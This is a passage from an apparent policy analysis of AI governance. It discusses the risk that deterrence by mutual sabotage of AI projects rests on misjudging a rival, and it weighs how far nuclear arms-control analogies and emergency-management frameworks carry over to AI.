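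Overestimating a rival's AI program could be as dangerous as being surprised by it. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain AI dominance on its own. A country that overestimated a rival's program could attack a project that posed no such threat.

### The dispute over nuclear analogies

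*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field.

Fujimoto and Benz defend the comparison for military AI. They argue that the stakes are similar, that nuclear treaties are the longest record of hostile superpowers verifying each other's promises, and that AI researchers already understand ideas such as deterrence. The point about treaties is the most useful because it concerns evidence. Familiar ideas make an argument easier to follow but don't make the comparison more accurate.

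They also acknowledge three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison had identified. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital while weapons are physical, and AI changes faster than negotiators can work. Because AI changes so quickly, even an assessment made in days can go out of date. A bomb design from August 1949 was still dangerous in 1953, but in December 2026 Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations to treat risk analyses from 2025 as out of date.

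Critics object mainly to copying nuclear institutions. Leaders of AI companies have suggested an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject nuclear nonproliferation as the model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara finds the debate too selective and thinks a wider look at the history of arms control would reveal both useful and irrelevant parallels.

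Both sides can be right about different uses of the analogy. CNAS compares AI with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to argue that one disaster could turn the public against a technology for decades. That argument doesn't require an AI failure to physically resemble a reactor accident. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Chinese guidelines for AI incidents use the same four phases as the country's general emergency law, from prevention to recovery. Officials can use those phases to assign responsibilities without assuming that experts will diagnose an AI incident as quickly as they locate an earthquake.
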